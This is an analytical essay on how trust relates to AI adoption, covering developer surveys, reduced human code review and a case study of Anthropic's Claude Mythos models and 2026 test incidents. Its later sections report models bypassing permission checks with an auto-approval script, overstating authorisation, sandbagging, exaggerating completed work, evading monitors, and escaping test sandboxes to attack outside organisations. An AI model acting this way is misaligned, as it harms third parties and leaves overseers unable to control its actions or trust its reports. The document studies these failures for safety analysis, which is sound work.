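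For 2026, Stack Overflow replaced the scale with a set of statements, and 14,304 people chose among them. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 87 per cent now have some trust in AI's output, up from 31 per cent, but the two figures come from very different questions. The most common choice, at 48 per cent, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". People who believe only what they can verify are trusting the verification. Another 16 per cent trusted AI for low-risk tasks only, and 16 per cent for many tasks but not important decisions. Only 6.6 per cent trusted it for many tasks including important decisions.

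The question about use changed too. It now covers AI agents and asks about a person's role at work, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so the table's last increase, from 79 to 83 per cent, may not be real. The 83 per cent figure comes from a training company's summary of the survey, Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

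Stack Overflow also relies on volunteers, recruited mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Many programmers now visit the site less because they ask an AI instead, so the keenest AI users may be the least likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow sells knowledge that people have checked, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise distrust of AI. These problems cast little doubt on the growth in use, but the evidence that trust fell is much weaker. Still, trust plainly did not have to rise for use to nearly double between 2023 and 2025.

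### The wider public

The largest study of the general public gives a similar picture. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, in a collaboration between the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They used representative sampling, and they defined trust as a willingness to rely on an AI's output, for example, or to share information with it. If everyone who trusts AI also uses it regularly, subtracting one share from the other gives the smallest possible share of people who use it without being willing to trust it:

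| Countries | Use AI regularly | Willing to trust it | Use it without trusting it (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 47 | 66% | 46% | 20% |
| Advanced economies | 58% | 39% | 19% |
| Emerging economies | 80% | 57% | 23% |

The comparison is imperfect because Gillespie and colleagues asked each person about only one of four topics, chosen at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might therefore have said they would not trust an AI to choose job candidates. But *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust was similarly low for generative systems like ChatGPT.

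Trust still seems to matter. People in emerging economies trust AI more and use it more, and so do younger people and graduates. We can't tell from a single survey whether they use it because they trust it or came to trust it by using it. Respondents also had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effects on society. A person can think a chatbot gives good answers, dislike what the company does with their data, and use it anyway.

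### Relying on a tool without trusting it

Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour helps to explain these results, and a little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a programmer needs T minutes to write a function by hand, and v minutes to ask an AI for a draft and test it. The draft is good with probability p, and otherwise the programmer throws it away and starts again. The expected time with AI is:

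v + (1 − p) × T

Using the AI saves time on average when the fraction of drafts that are good is greater than the time to get and test a draft divided by the time to write the function by hand. If writing the function takes an hour and getting and testing a draft takes ten minutes, more than one draft in six must be good. A tool that fails half the time would still cut the average from 60 minutes to 40, even if the programmer writes the function by hand after every bad draft. The programmer could therefore truthfully tell the Stack Overflow survey that they distrust the tool's accuracy and still use it all day.

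If testing is slow, the AI has to be much better before it saves any time. When v is 45 minutes, three in four of its drafts must be good. The formula no longer applies where nobody can test the output before it takes effect, as with some changes to a live system, because a failure there does more harm than wasting time. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of developers used AI to write code in familiar areas, but only 20 per cent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones customers depend on.

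So people can use an AI without trusting it, and trust is not the only reason they might stop checking its output. A tired employee can copy an answer they don't trust, and the developers who trust AI "when I can easily verify" may not always verify. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. These figures don't show how often this happened or how much was at stake.

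The Stack Overflow question was about accuracy, whereas the storyline's second link concerns alignment. Distrust of a tool's accuracy gives limited protection against misalignment, because a developer who expects bugs will run tests that look for bugs, and an AI with hidden aims could pass all of them. The low trust reported in the surveys therefore does not mean that people are watching for the misalignment described in the scenarios.

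### Orders and the fear of falling behind

Some people use AI because their employer tells them to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) reports that Shopify expects all its staff to use AI effectively and that Coinbase fired some engineers for not taking it up. An engineer in that position might use AI every day without trusting it. The pressure can also be informal. Half of the employees in Gillespie's survey felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI.

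He and colleagues studied a mid-sized business software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main code. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

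The firm reached its target in the tenth month, but the announcement had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI, then kept growing as they used it more, to about 1.5 times its earlier level on the researchers' main estimate. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for all developers at once, and He and colleagues cannot tell how much of it was due to AI. The order probably mattered mostly because it got people to start using AI. By the last few months of the study, only 36 developers still worked without it.

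### When nobody has time to read the code

The firm's reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The firm made up most of the difference with software:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
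| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests roughly tripled. For every 100 the firm used to handle, it now handles 310. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, nine times as many. The number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work but covering a smaller share of the code. To keep commenting on 39 per cent of pull requests, they would have had to comment on about 121.

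Trust in AI-written code doesn't seem to explain the decline in human review. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Reviewers were just as likely to look at those labelled as AI work, and wrote about 9 per cent more comments on them. If reviewers had come to trust the AI, they should have let its code through more easily than a colleague's. Instead, human review became less common for all code, as one would expect if people had run out of time. Somebody did have to decide that an AI reviewer was good enough, which takes some confidence, but the study recorded only what people did.

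So far the firm has little evidence that this was a mistake. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers had always approved about half of all pull requests without comment, so some of the lost human review may have been a formality, and the automated reviewers may also work well.

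But these are weak tests of quality, because somebody has to notice a fault before they can undo it, and fewer people were looking for faults. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied a single company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms probably can't expect a much larger gain in output.

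AI has reduced the effort of writing code more than the effort a person needs to understand it. A firm can respond by hiring more reviewers, accepting fewer changes, or having people read a smaller share of the code. The last option costs least in the short run, and a firm can end up doing this without deciding to. He et al. recommend that firms set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes may go ahead without a human reviewer.

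### Competition without deception or misplaced trust

Competition could push a whole industry the same way. Imagine two insurers that each make £10 million a year while people decide their claims. If one lets an AI decide, it cuts its prices, takes customers from its rival and makes £12 million, while the rival makes £6 million. If both switch, lower prices use up the savings, bad decisions cost them money, and each makes £8 million. Each firm makes more by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and end up worse off, even if their directors agree that the AI is unreliable.

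Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in these roles, organisations that replace people will tend to do better than those that don't. People then lose their bargaining power along with their jobs. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to worry about a strike.

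The changes could also reinforce one another. Wealthy AI-run businesses could lobby for rules that suit them, and a public that gets its news and advice from AI might find it harder to organise against them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence in this way even if no AI ever deceived anyone or planned to take over, and each system did exactly what its owner asked.

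This account needs only the storyline's third and fourth links, in which autonomy and integration grow and become hard to reverse. It does not require anyone to mistake good behaviour for alignment, or the AI to have a hidden flaw. Better tests of whether an AI is honest would not help much, because the AI might be honest and pass them.

The argument is stronger for a single market than for society as a whole. In the insurance example, a law requiring people to decide claims would put both firms back on £10 million, giving both a reason to support it. Governments often solve problems of this kind, and people with good AI advisers might see the danger sooner than they would alone. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues depends on governments losing either the will or the ability to act before enough people object. The software firm's experience shows only the start of this process. Its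 managers handed a lot of reviewing to machines, but they could still reverse that decision by accepting slower work.

### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect competition to have much less effect where mistakes have serious consequences. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's adoption of those products. Even if invention speeds up, product development and adoption have their own limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main economic effects to take decades.

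Safety concerns limit adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, because organisations find it hard to anticipate how a more complex model will fail. Adoption is also limited by regulation, especially for medical devices, and by the need for organisations to change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around it.

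Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against counting users without asking how much they use AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. This point is now out of date for programmers. Among developers who use AI daily, 31 per cent now use it for at least four hours a day. A smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026 found 59 per cent of respondents using AI agents, up from 31 per cent in 2025. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI work rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent in roughly a year.

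Programming is an unusually easy case, though, because tests find many mistakes quickly and no regulator has to approve a new way of writing code. The slow-adoption argument fits medicine better. Researchers tested AI-supported breast screening in the MASAI trial, and in a 2026 paper Pedersen and colleagues reported how well Norwegian doctors performed colonoscopies once they no longer had AI assistance. Waymo's slow, staged expansion in California also fits the argument well.

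Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples are less reassuring. The medical software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to explain why hospitals should be slow to adopt complex models, but hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness emerged. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators introduced new curbs, including automatic trading halts, only afterwards.

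Employees can also adopt AI before their employer does. Gillespie and colleagues found in a survey that most people who used AI at work chose free public tools over ones their employer provided, and almost half of employees admitted to breaking their organisation's rules on AI. Approval procedures can only slow the uses that somebody submits for approval, so a hospital might spend three years evaluating a diagnostic system while its doctors describe difficult cases to a chatbot on their phones. The survey covered all kinds of work, so it doesn't show how common this is in medicine.

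### What a loss of trust would change

These explanations predict different reactions to a serious AI failure. If people had adopted AI because they trusted it, a scandal should make them use it less. If they had adopted it to save time or keep up with a rival, they might complain about it and carry on:

| Kind of adoption | Main reason for it | Likely effect of losing trust |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer asks for drafts and tests them | Drafts save time and mistakes are cheap to find | Small, perhaps with more careful tests |
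| An employee uses AI because managers expect it | Orders and fear of falling behind | Small until the managers change their minds |
| A firm lets software review most of its code | More code than its reviewers can read | Slow, since the firm must hire people or produce less |
| A user gives an agent full access to a computer | Convenience and a good experience so far | Possibly immediate |
| A regulator allows AI into a dangerous setting | Evidence from trials or staged use | Fast, if the regulator can still withdraw permission |

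Trust matters most in the last two rows, where someone decides to let an AI act with less protection against its mistakes. Such decisions are a small part of everyday use, but they include the most important ones in Bostrom's story and *AI 2027*. The first three kinds of adoption can make them harder to reverse. A firm that distrusts its AI reviewer after a bad failure can switch it off in a minute, but at the software company's volumes, each human reviewer would then face about twice as many pull requests as before.

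## Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Companies rarely explain publicly why they let an AI act with less supervision, but Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, largely because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and instead offered it to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's staff had been using early versions since 24 February, and the model worked on research, the training of other models and the company's security.

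### The careful guide and the harder climb

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Mythos Preview, describes the model as by a significant margin the best-aligned that Anthropic had released. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

Anthropic explains how both could be true by comparing the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide. A novice guide may be more careless, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide's skill lets them reach the most dangerous and remote parts of the mountain. The added danger can outweigh the guide's greater care.

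A more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong. It often solves problems in ways that are hard to follow, so users learn less from a casual glance at its work. It can also work productively alone, which gives users a natural incentive to watch it less closely. Anthropic reports that its staff saw unprecedented reliability and alignment in early use of Claude Mythos Preview and "accordingly have come to use it quite broadly", often with more access and less frequent human interaction than they gave earlier models.

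This is unusually direct evidence for the second and third links of the storyline, since a developer cites good behaviour as its reason for widening an AI's role. But Anthropic mentions reliability and alignment together, so we can't tell how much each influenced the decision. Engineers would have given more work to a model that finished more of it even if they had never thought about alignment.

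The analogy is also limited to guides who make mistakes, such as misjudging the weather, and doesn't cover a guide who wants to kill the clients. Anthropic can use the analogy only because it believes that Mythos Preview has no significant hidden aims, and that belief needs a separate argument.

### What the early versions did

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of the model. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions. Typically the model took reckless measures to get round an obstacle in a difficult task. Early versions searched for login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. One version published internal technical material on a public website while preparing it for a colleague. When a researcher asked another version to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations, including other users'.

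Anthropic's software blocked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from starting a second agent with no permission checks, so the model started one with the ordinary checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever a prompt appeared.

In rarer cases the model seemed to hide what it had done. One version came across the exact answer to a problem by a method it had been told not to use, then worked on the problem independently and reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none in the final version. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity during such episodes found patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

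Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means, and was not pursuing some other goal. Even these early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than their predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. They caused more alarming incidents because they were more capable and people had given them more to do. This supports the fifth link, although the flaw was not entirely hidden. Opus 4.6 also sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, and Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour while training Mythos Preview, but did not foresee how serious it would become in real use.

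Anthropic added training tasks that provoked such behaviour and penalised it. Penalties might also teach a model to hide a fault better, which is Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem. To try to prevent this, Anthropic gave no reward for completing the new tasks, so a model had nothing to gain from quietly breaking a rule. It also made the tasks unlike its alignment tests, so that the model could not pass those tests just by practising them. The design seems sensible, but Anthropic had little time to see whether it worked. Six weeks passed between the model's first internal use and its announcement, and the final version existed for only part of that time.

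### How a safer model can do more harm

Some invented numbers show how large the effect in the mountaineering analogy can be. Suppose a company replaces an AI agent with a successor that is ten times more reliable. Because the successor is so good, the company gives it 50 times as many tasks, including work in which a failure costs 20 times as much:

| | Older agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 10,000 | 500,000 |
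| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures per day | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of each failure | 100 | 2,000 |
| Expected loss per day | 100 | 10,000 |

The expected loss is the number of tasks times the failure rate times the loss per failure. With the better agent, the company's expected loss is 50 × 1/10 × 20 = 100 times as large. To keep it at 100 a day, the successor's failure rate per task would have to be 1/1,000 of the older agent's.

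If the company had changed only the model, its loss would have fallen to 10 a day. Most of the difference therefore comes from how people chose to use the successor. In reality, though, a more skilful agent might also do more damage with the same access.

The wider use may still be worthwhile. If each task is worth 1, the older agent produces 10,000 a day and loses 100, while the successor produces 500,000 and loses 10,000. Most firms would accept the larger losses for that much more output. Accepting them would be harder to justify if they fell on other people, and the average daily loss is a poor measure of risk when a single failure could be irreversible.

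The calculation so far leaves out checking. Suppose the company's staff can review 5,000 tasks a day and prevent every failure they find. With the older agent, they cover half the work and cut the loss from 100 to 50. With the successor, they work just as carefully but cover only 1 per cent of the tasks, which cuts the loss from 10,000 to 9,900.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, reaches a similar conclusion without the numbers. It rates the risk that misaligned actions by Mythos Preview would substantially contribute to seriously harmful outcomes as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic concludes that maintaining its safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that it must speed up its work on them.

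### What the checks missed

Anthropic delayed staff use of the first version of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent for 24 hours to run alignment tests, which it had not done with any earlier model. Specialists ran about a dozen kinds of test at once, found no evidence of coherent bad aims, and recommended going ahead. But they missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring.

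Anthropic gives several reasons. The worst failures happened in long working sessions, which are hard for its automated testers to imitate. The model also did fewer kinds of work because only a small group could use it, and a 24-hour deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Rarity alone would have made the failures hard to find. If a model does something dangerous in one session in 100,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it won't happen in 10,000 test sessions.

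Anthropic also admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. In about 8 per cent of the episodes in one stage of training, the software that scored the model could see its written reasoning. Anthropic tries to prevent this because a model might learn to write only reasoning that earns a good score, which would make the reasoning less informative to the people and programs that monitor it. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic does not know how much difference it made.

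Monitoring had gaps too. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. An AI monitor flagged both incidents, but the next stage did not pass them on to a person. That stage discards about 95 per cent of the flags it receives from the monitor that reads whole sessions, and around 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways past the monitoring, and their best method escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to discover such methods unaided, so Anthropic's protection depends partly on the model not knowing how the monitoring works.

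In a separate exercise, Anthropic trained a model that would put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit did not detect this behaviour, although it had found the flawed model in each of the three earlier exercises. Anthropic's monitoring of live use did recognise it. Still, the exercise shows on a small scale how a flaw can stay hidden until people start using a system in a new way.

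Anthropic does not think its errors posed a significant danger with a model at this level, but says the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. The case is mixed evidence for the claim that scrutiny falls as autonomy grows. People interacted with the model less often while it worked, but Anthropic had improved its automated monitoring since Opus 4.6 and added the new round of tests. People still reviewed code before it entered the company's shared programs, and no critical part of its research relied on Claude without human checks.

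Anthropic cites those human checks as one reason for its low estimate of the risk that a model could quietly sabotage safety research. It expects to rely on them less as models become more reliable, which would be the next stage of a trust ratchet in its own work, and acknowledges that this will weaken its argument.

### The argument from earlier models

Anthropic's main worry is what it calls coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues a consistent set of bad aims across most of what it does, perhaps while hiding them. Part of its case that Mythos Preview has no such aims rests on the models that came before it. This continuity argument runs as follows:

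1. Models up to Opus 4.6 lacked the skill to hide bad aims reliably across a huge amount of use, some of it in high-stakes situations.
2. If any of them had been pursuing such aims, warning signs would probably have appeared.
3. Anthropic saw none, so its way of developing models tends to produce ones without such aims.
4. It developed Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way.
5. Mythos Preview is therefore unlikely to have such aims either.

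This argument is better than pointing to a clean record alone, because it depends on the earlier models having been bad at deception. A bad liar who has never been caught lying is probably honest. If a model with hidden aims would have had a 95 per cent chance of being caught, a clean record multiplies the odds that it has no hidden aims by 20 (1 ÷ 0.05). If the model were skilful enough to have only a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the same record would only double those odds.

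Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases. Its experiments gave the argument some support, since small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But those experiments used variants of Claude Sonnet 4, a much less capable model.

Mythos Preview was also slightly better than earlier models at hiding what it was doing. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When models reasoned at length in writing, earlier ones almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time. That rate is still low, but a clean record will be weaker evidence of trustworthiness with each model that gets better at this. Eventually the first step of the argument will no longer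 be true of the latest models, and Anthropic will need a different reason to trust their successors.

The argument also requires people to notice warning signs when they occur. In August 2026 Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside company's system in January, which its first search had missed. The record therefore looked cleaner in April than it was, although unauthorised access does not prove a hidden aim.

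A post from Redwood Research examines Anthropic's claim that it would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. According to the post, the reliability of such assessments is not yet critical, because models at this level of capability seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That may be right, but it is another argument that holds only while models remain fairly weak.

### Autonomy as something to earn

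Anthropic's decision to widen the model's role is also consistent with its stated policy. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic says it expects to let models act independently in more situations as it becomes more confident in their values. It regards giving an AI irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step, and wants to avoid taking it now where possible.

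There is a good case for starting with tight limits on an AI and relaxing them as evidence of good values accumulates. Nobody can yet verify an AI's values directly, and the limits may prevent a disaster if its values are bad. They also prevent some useful work if its values are good, and that loss matters more relative to the risk of disaster as the evidence grows. Keeping the limits for ever would waste a great deal if the AI was trustworthy all along.

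Extending autonomy gradually can also produce evidence that people could not get otherwise. Monitored use revealed how recklessly Mythos Preview could behave, which the 24-hour tests had not. Anthropic was then able to retrain the model before announcing it. A company that waited for complete assurance from tests might wait indefinitely, or be falsely reassured by them.

But a policy of earned autonomy will work as a ratchet unless the AI can also lose autonomy. Anthropic responded to the incidents with retraining and new technical controls, while its staff went on using the model widely. That may well have been a reasonable response to rare failures, but it would be easier to judge if the company had said beforehand how many failures, or how serious a failure, would make it reduce the model's access. Without such a limit, people have to decide whether to reduce access when their work already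 depends on the model, and each new incident may seem only a little worse than one they have accepted.

The evidence should also concern the powers the AI is about to receive. Anthropic points out that its records of internal use would be less informative if staff began using the model with a new kind of software.

A promise of autonomy can make good behaviour harder to interpret, because it gives a model a reason to behave well whatever its aims are, as it does with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's policy would be safest with a model that could not plan far enough ahead to behave well for the sake of later autonomy, or with tests that could distinguish that motive from good aims. Anthropic also decides whether its own models have earned more autonomy and benefits from the extra work they do, so outside checks would make the decision more credible.

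### Was the behaviour good in the first place?

The storyline begins with an AI that appears to behave well. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research researcher who complained that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 exaggerated their work, disputes this starting point. He thinks current models are plainly misaligned in an everyday sense, at least on long tasks that are hard to check. If a human colleague oversold work and hid shortcuts this often, he would consider that person pathologically dishonest.

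Greenblatt calls the pattern *apparent-success-seeking*. A model acts as if its aim were to appear successful, even at the expense of doing what the user asked. Having another copy of the model review the work helps, but less than one might hope. Agents that set up their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to softer reviews. Greenblatt has also seen reviewers convinced by written summaries that an agent had succeeded when it had cheated, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that type of cheating. Runs that cheat accomplish less but can look better, so a company that uses its models to check one another may learn little about real progress from a good review.

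He found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much more misaligned than their system cards led him to expect. He attributes the gap partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own measurements and use. He also thinks commercial incentives may have led the company to understate problems.

One of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview gives Greenblatt's complaint some support. The company tested whether its models' claims matched what had really happened on more than 100 coding tasks. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 all scored close to the maximum for honesty. If Opus 4.6 can score that well and still regularly mislead Greenblatt on harder work, a similar score is weak evidence that Mythos Preview would not. The 24-hour tests did find behaviour closer to what he describes. An early version of Mythos Preview invented steps it had not completed and knowingly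 submitted incorrect proofs to difficult mathematical problems. Anthropic noted that the model's competence made this harder to spot.

Greenblatt had not tested Mythos Preview and thought it might already have improved on the faults that are easiest to notice. In other tests, Anthropic found that the model made misleading claims about its own actions less often than earlier models did. As with Leike's more favourable account, the difference may be due to how easily people can check the work.

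If so, the first step in the storyline needs a small change. People may be responding to work that looks good, and the most dangerous faults may be visible to anyone who examines the work for long enough. Flaws would then stay hidden less because the AI is cunning and more because its users lack time. Someone who sees the flaws may also keep using the model, as Greenblatt does. He runs these models unattended for long periods, and says he relied on Opus 4.6 more than usual to write the post criticising it.

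### The models that followed

Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk barely changed for more than a year, and then rose:

| Model | Assessment | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Very low |
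| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Low |

The first two ratings come from Anthropic's (2025) report on Opus 4 and its later report on Opus 4.6, which staff were already using heavily. The summary for Mythos 5 originally gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed assessment. The rating for Sonnet 5, a smaller model, comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (30 June 2026). These labels are judgements without probabilities, so nobody can work out how much riskier one model is than another.

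Alignment did not improve with every release. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment, roughly level with Opus 4.8 and ahead of its other earlier models. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the company's automated behavioural tests but slightly worse than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September model. Meanwhile, many more people gained access, as the public could use both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 under the name Fable. These public versions have extra safeguards, mainly against misuse such as cyberattacks. The safeguards do much less to stop a model from going too far in an ordinary task.

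Mythos 5.1 still showed the behaviour that had caused problems in the spring. In rare cases it worked around safety checks or faulty permission controls, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised. Very occasionally it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic saw this in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. At a million outputs a day, a rate just below that limit would mean nearly 100 cases a day.

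The model was also better at avoiding detection. On LinuxArena, another test of secret side tasks, it scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had introduced a stronger monitor in the meantime, which made up for much of the difference:

| Model and monitor | Undetected success without written reasoning | Undetected success with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, watched by Opus 4.6 | 15% | 15% |
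| Mythos 5.1, watched by Opus 4.8 | 22% | 13.9% |

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1's results on covert tasks and on control over its written reasoning as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It does not think Mythos 5.1 is significantly more able to undermine current oversight than Mythos Preview was in April. Both conclusions are reasonable, because the company improved its monitoring as the models improved, and its oversight would have weakened if it had kept the old monitor.

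Anthropic had raised the overall rating to "low" in an August report because disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests made it less certain of its assessment. The company thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, and it did not conclude that the newest model was more misaligned.

By then Anthropic had also become more dependent on its models. It believed that using them internally was key to maintaining its rate of progress, although it saw no clear sign of a dramatic acceleration. It could quickly revoke a model's access, but its research would probably slow down unless an older model could do most of the same work.

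## The 2026 incidents and whether trust was withdrawn

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each announced that AI models had attacked, or tried to attack, real organisations during tests. All three then took some powers away from the models. Their responses are a good test of the storyline's fourth link, that people find it hard to withdraw autonomy once they have granted it.

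### What the models did

The incidents all began with cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to solve a hacking problem, usually by breaking into a computer system set up for the test. Developers and outside testers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, and they usually switch off the filters that stop the public from using the model to hack.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test, which they took from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on its own network. Hugging Face had separately detected the intruder and was already containing it when the two companies made contact. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*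 (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Hugging Face's records show about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the case that later worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

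The AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own case on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system in an unusual way. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The 10 runs were nine of the 43 that used Mythos 5 and one of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

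AISI and Anthropic acted quickly once they noticed the incidents, but noticing took days or months. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review, but the oldest case in its July review dated from April, and the one it found in August was from January. According to IST, OpenAI's agents were already collaborating on their attack in early May. A permission can therefore last for months after the first good reason to end it.

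### Old assumptions about new models

AISI says it gave its agents open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also didn't tell the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. This supports the second link as well as the fourth, since testers left out a precaution partly because they expected the models to behave well.

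Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. IST reports that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up. Years without an escape could make such an environment look secure, even though its record of holding weaker models is poor evidence that it will hold a stronger one.

Anthropic's first explanation was also too generous to its models. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It regretted basing strong claims about Claude's beliefs only on what Claude said they were.

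Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed what it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself during the original incident, which Anthropic had found encouraging, but it continued its attack in most reruns.

In the assessment, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its checks before release, and a model that attacks outsiders in roughly 30 per cent of such tests still needs close supervision.

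The diagnosis affects what a company should withdraw. If the problem is an open internet connection, engineers can close it and start again. If the model is reckless, the company may also need to give it less freedom in other kinds of work.

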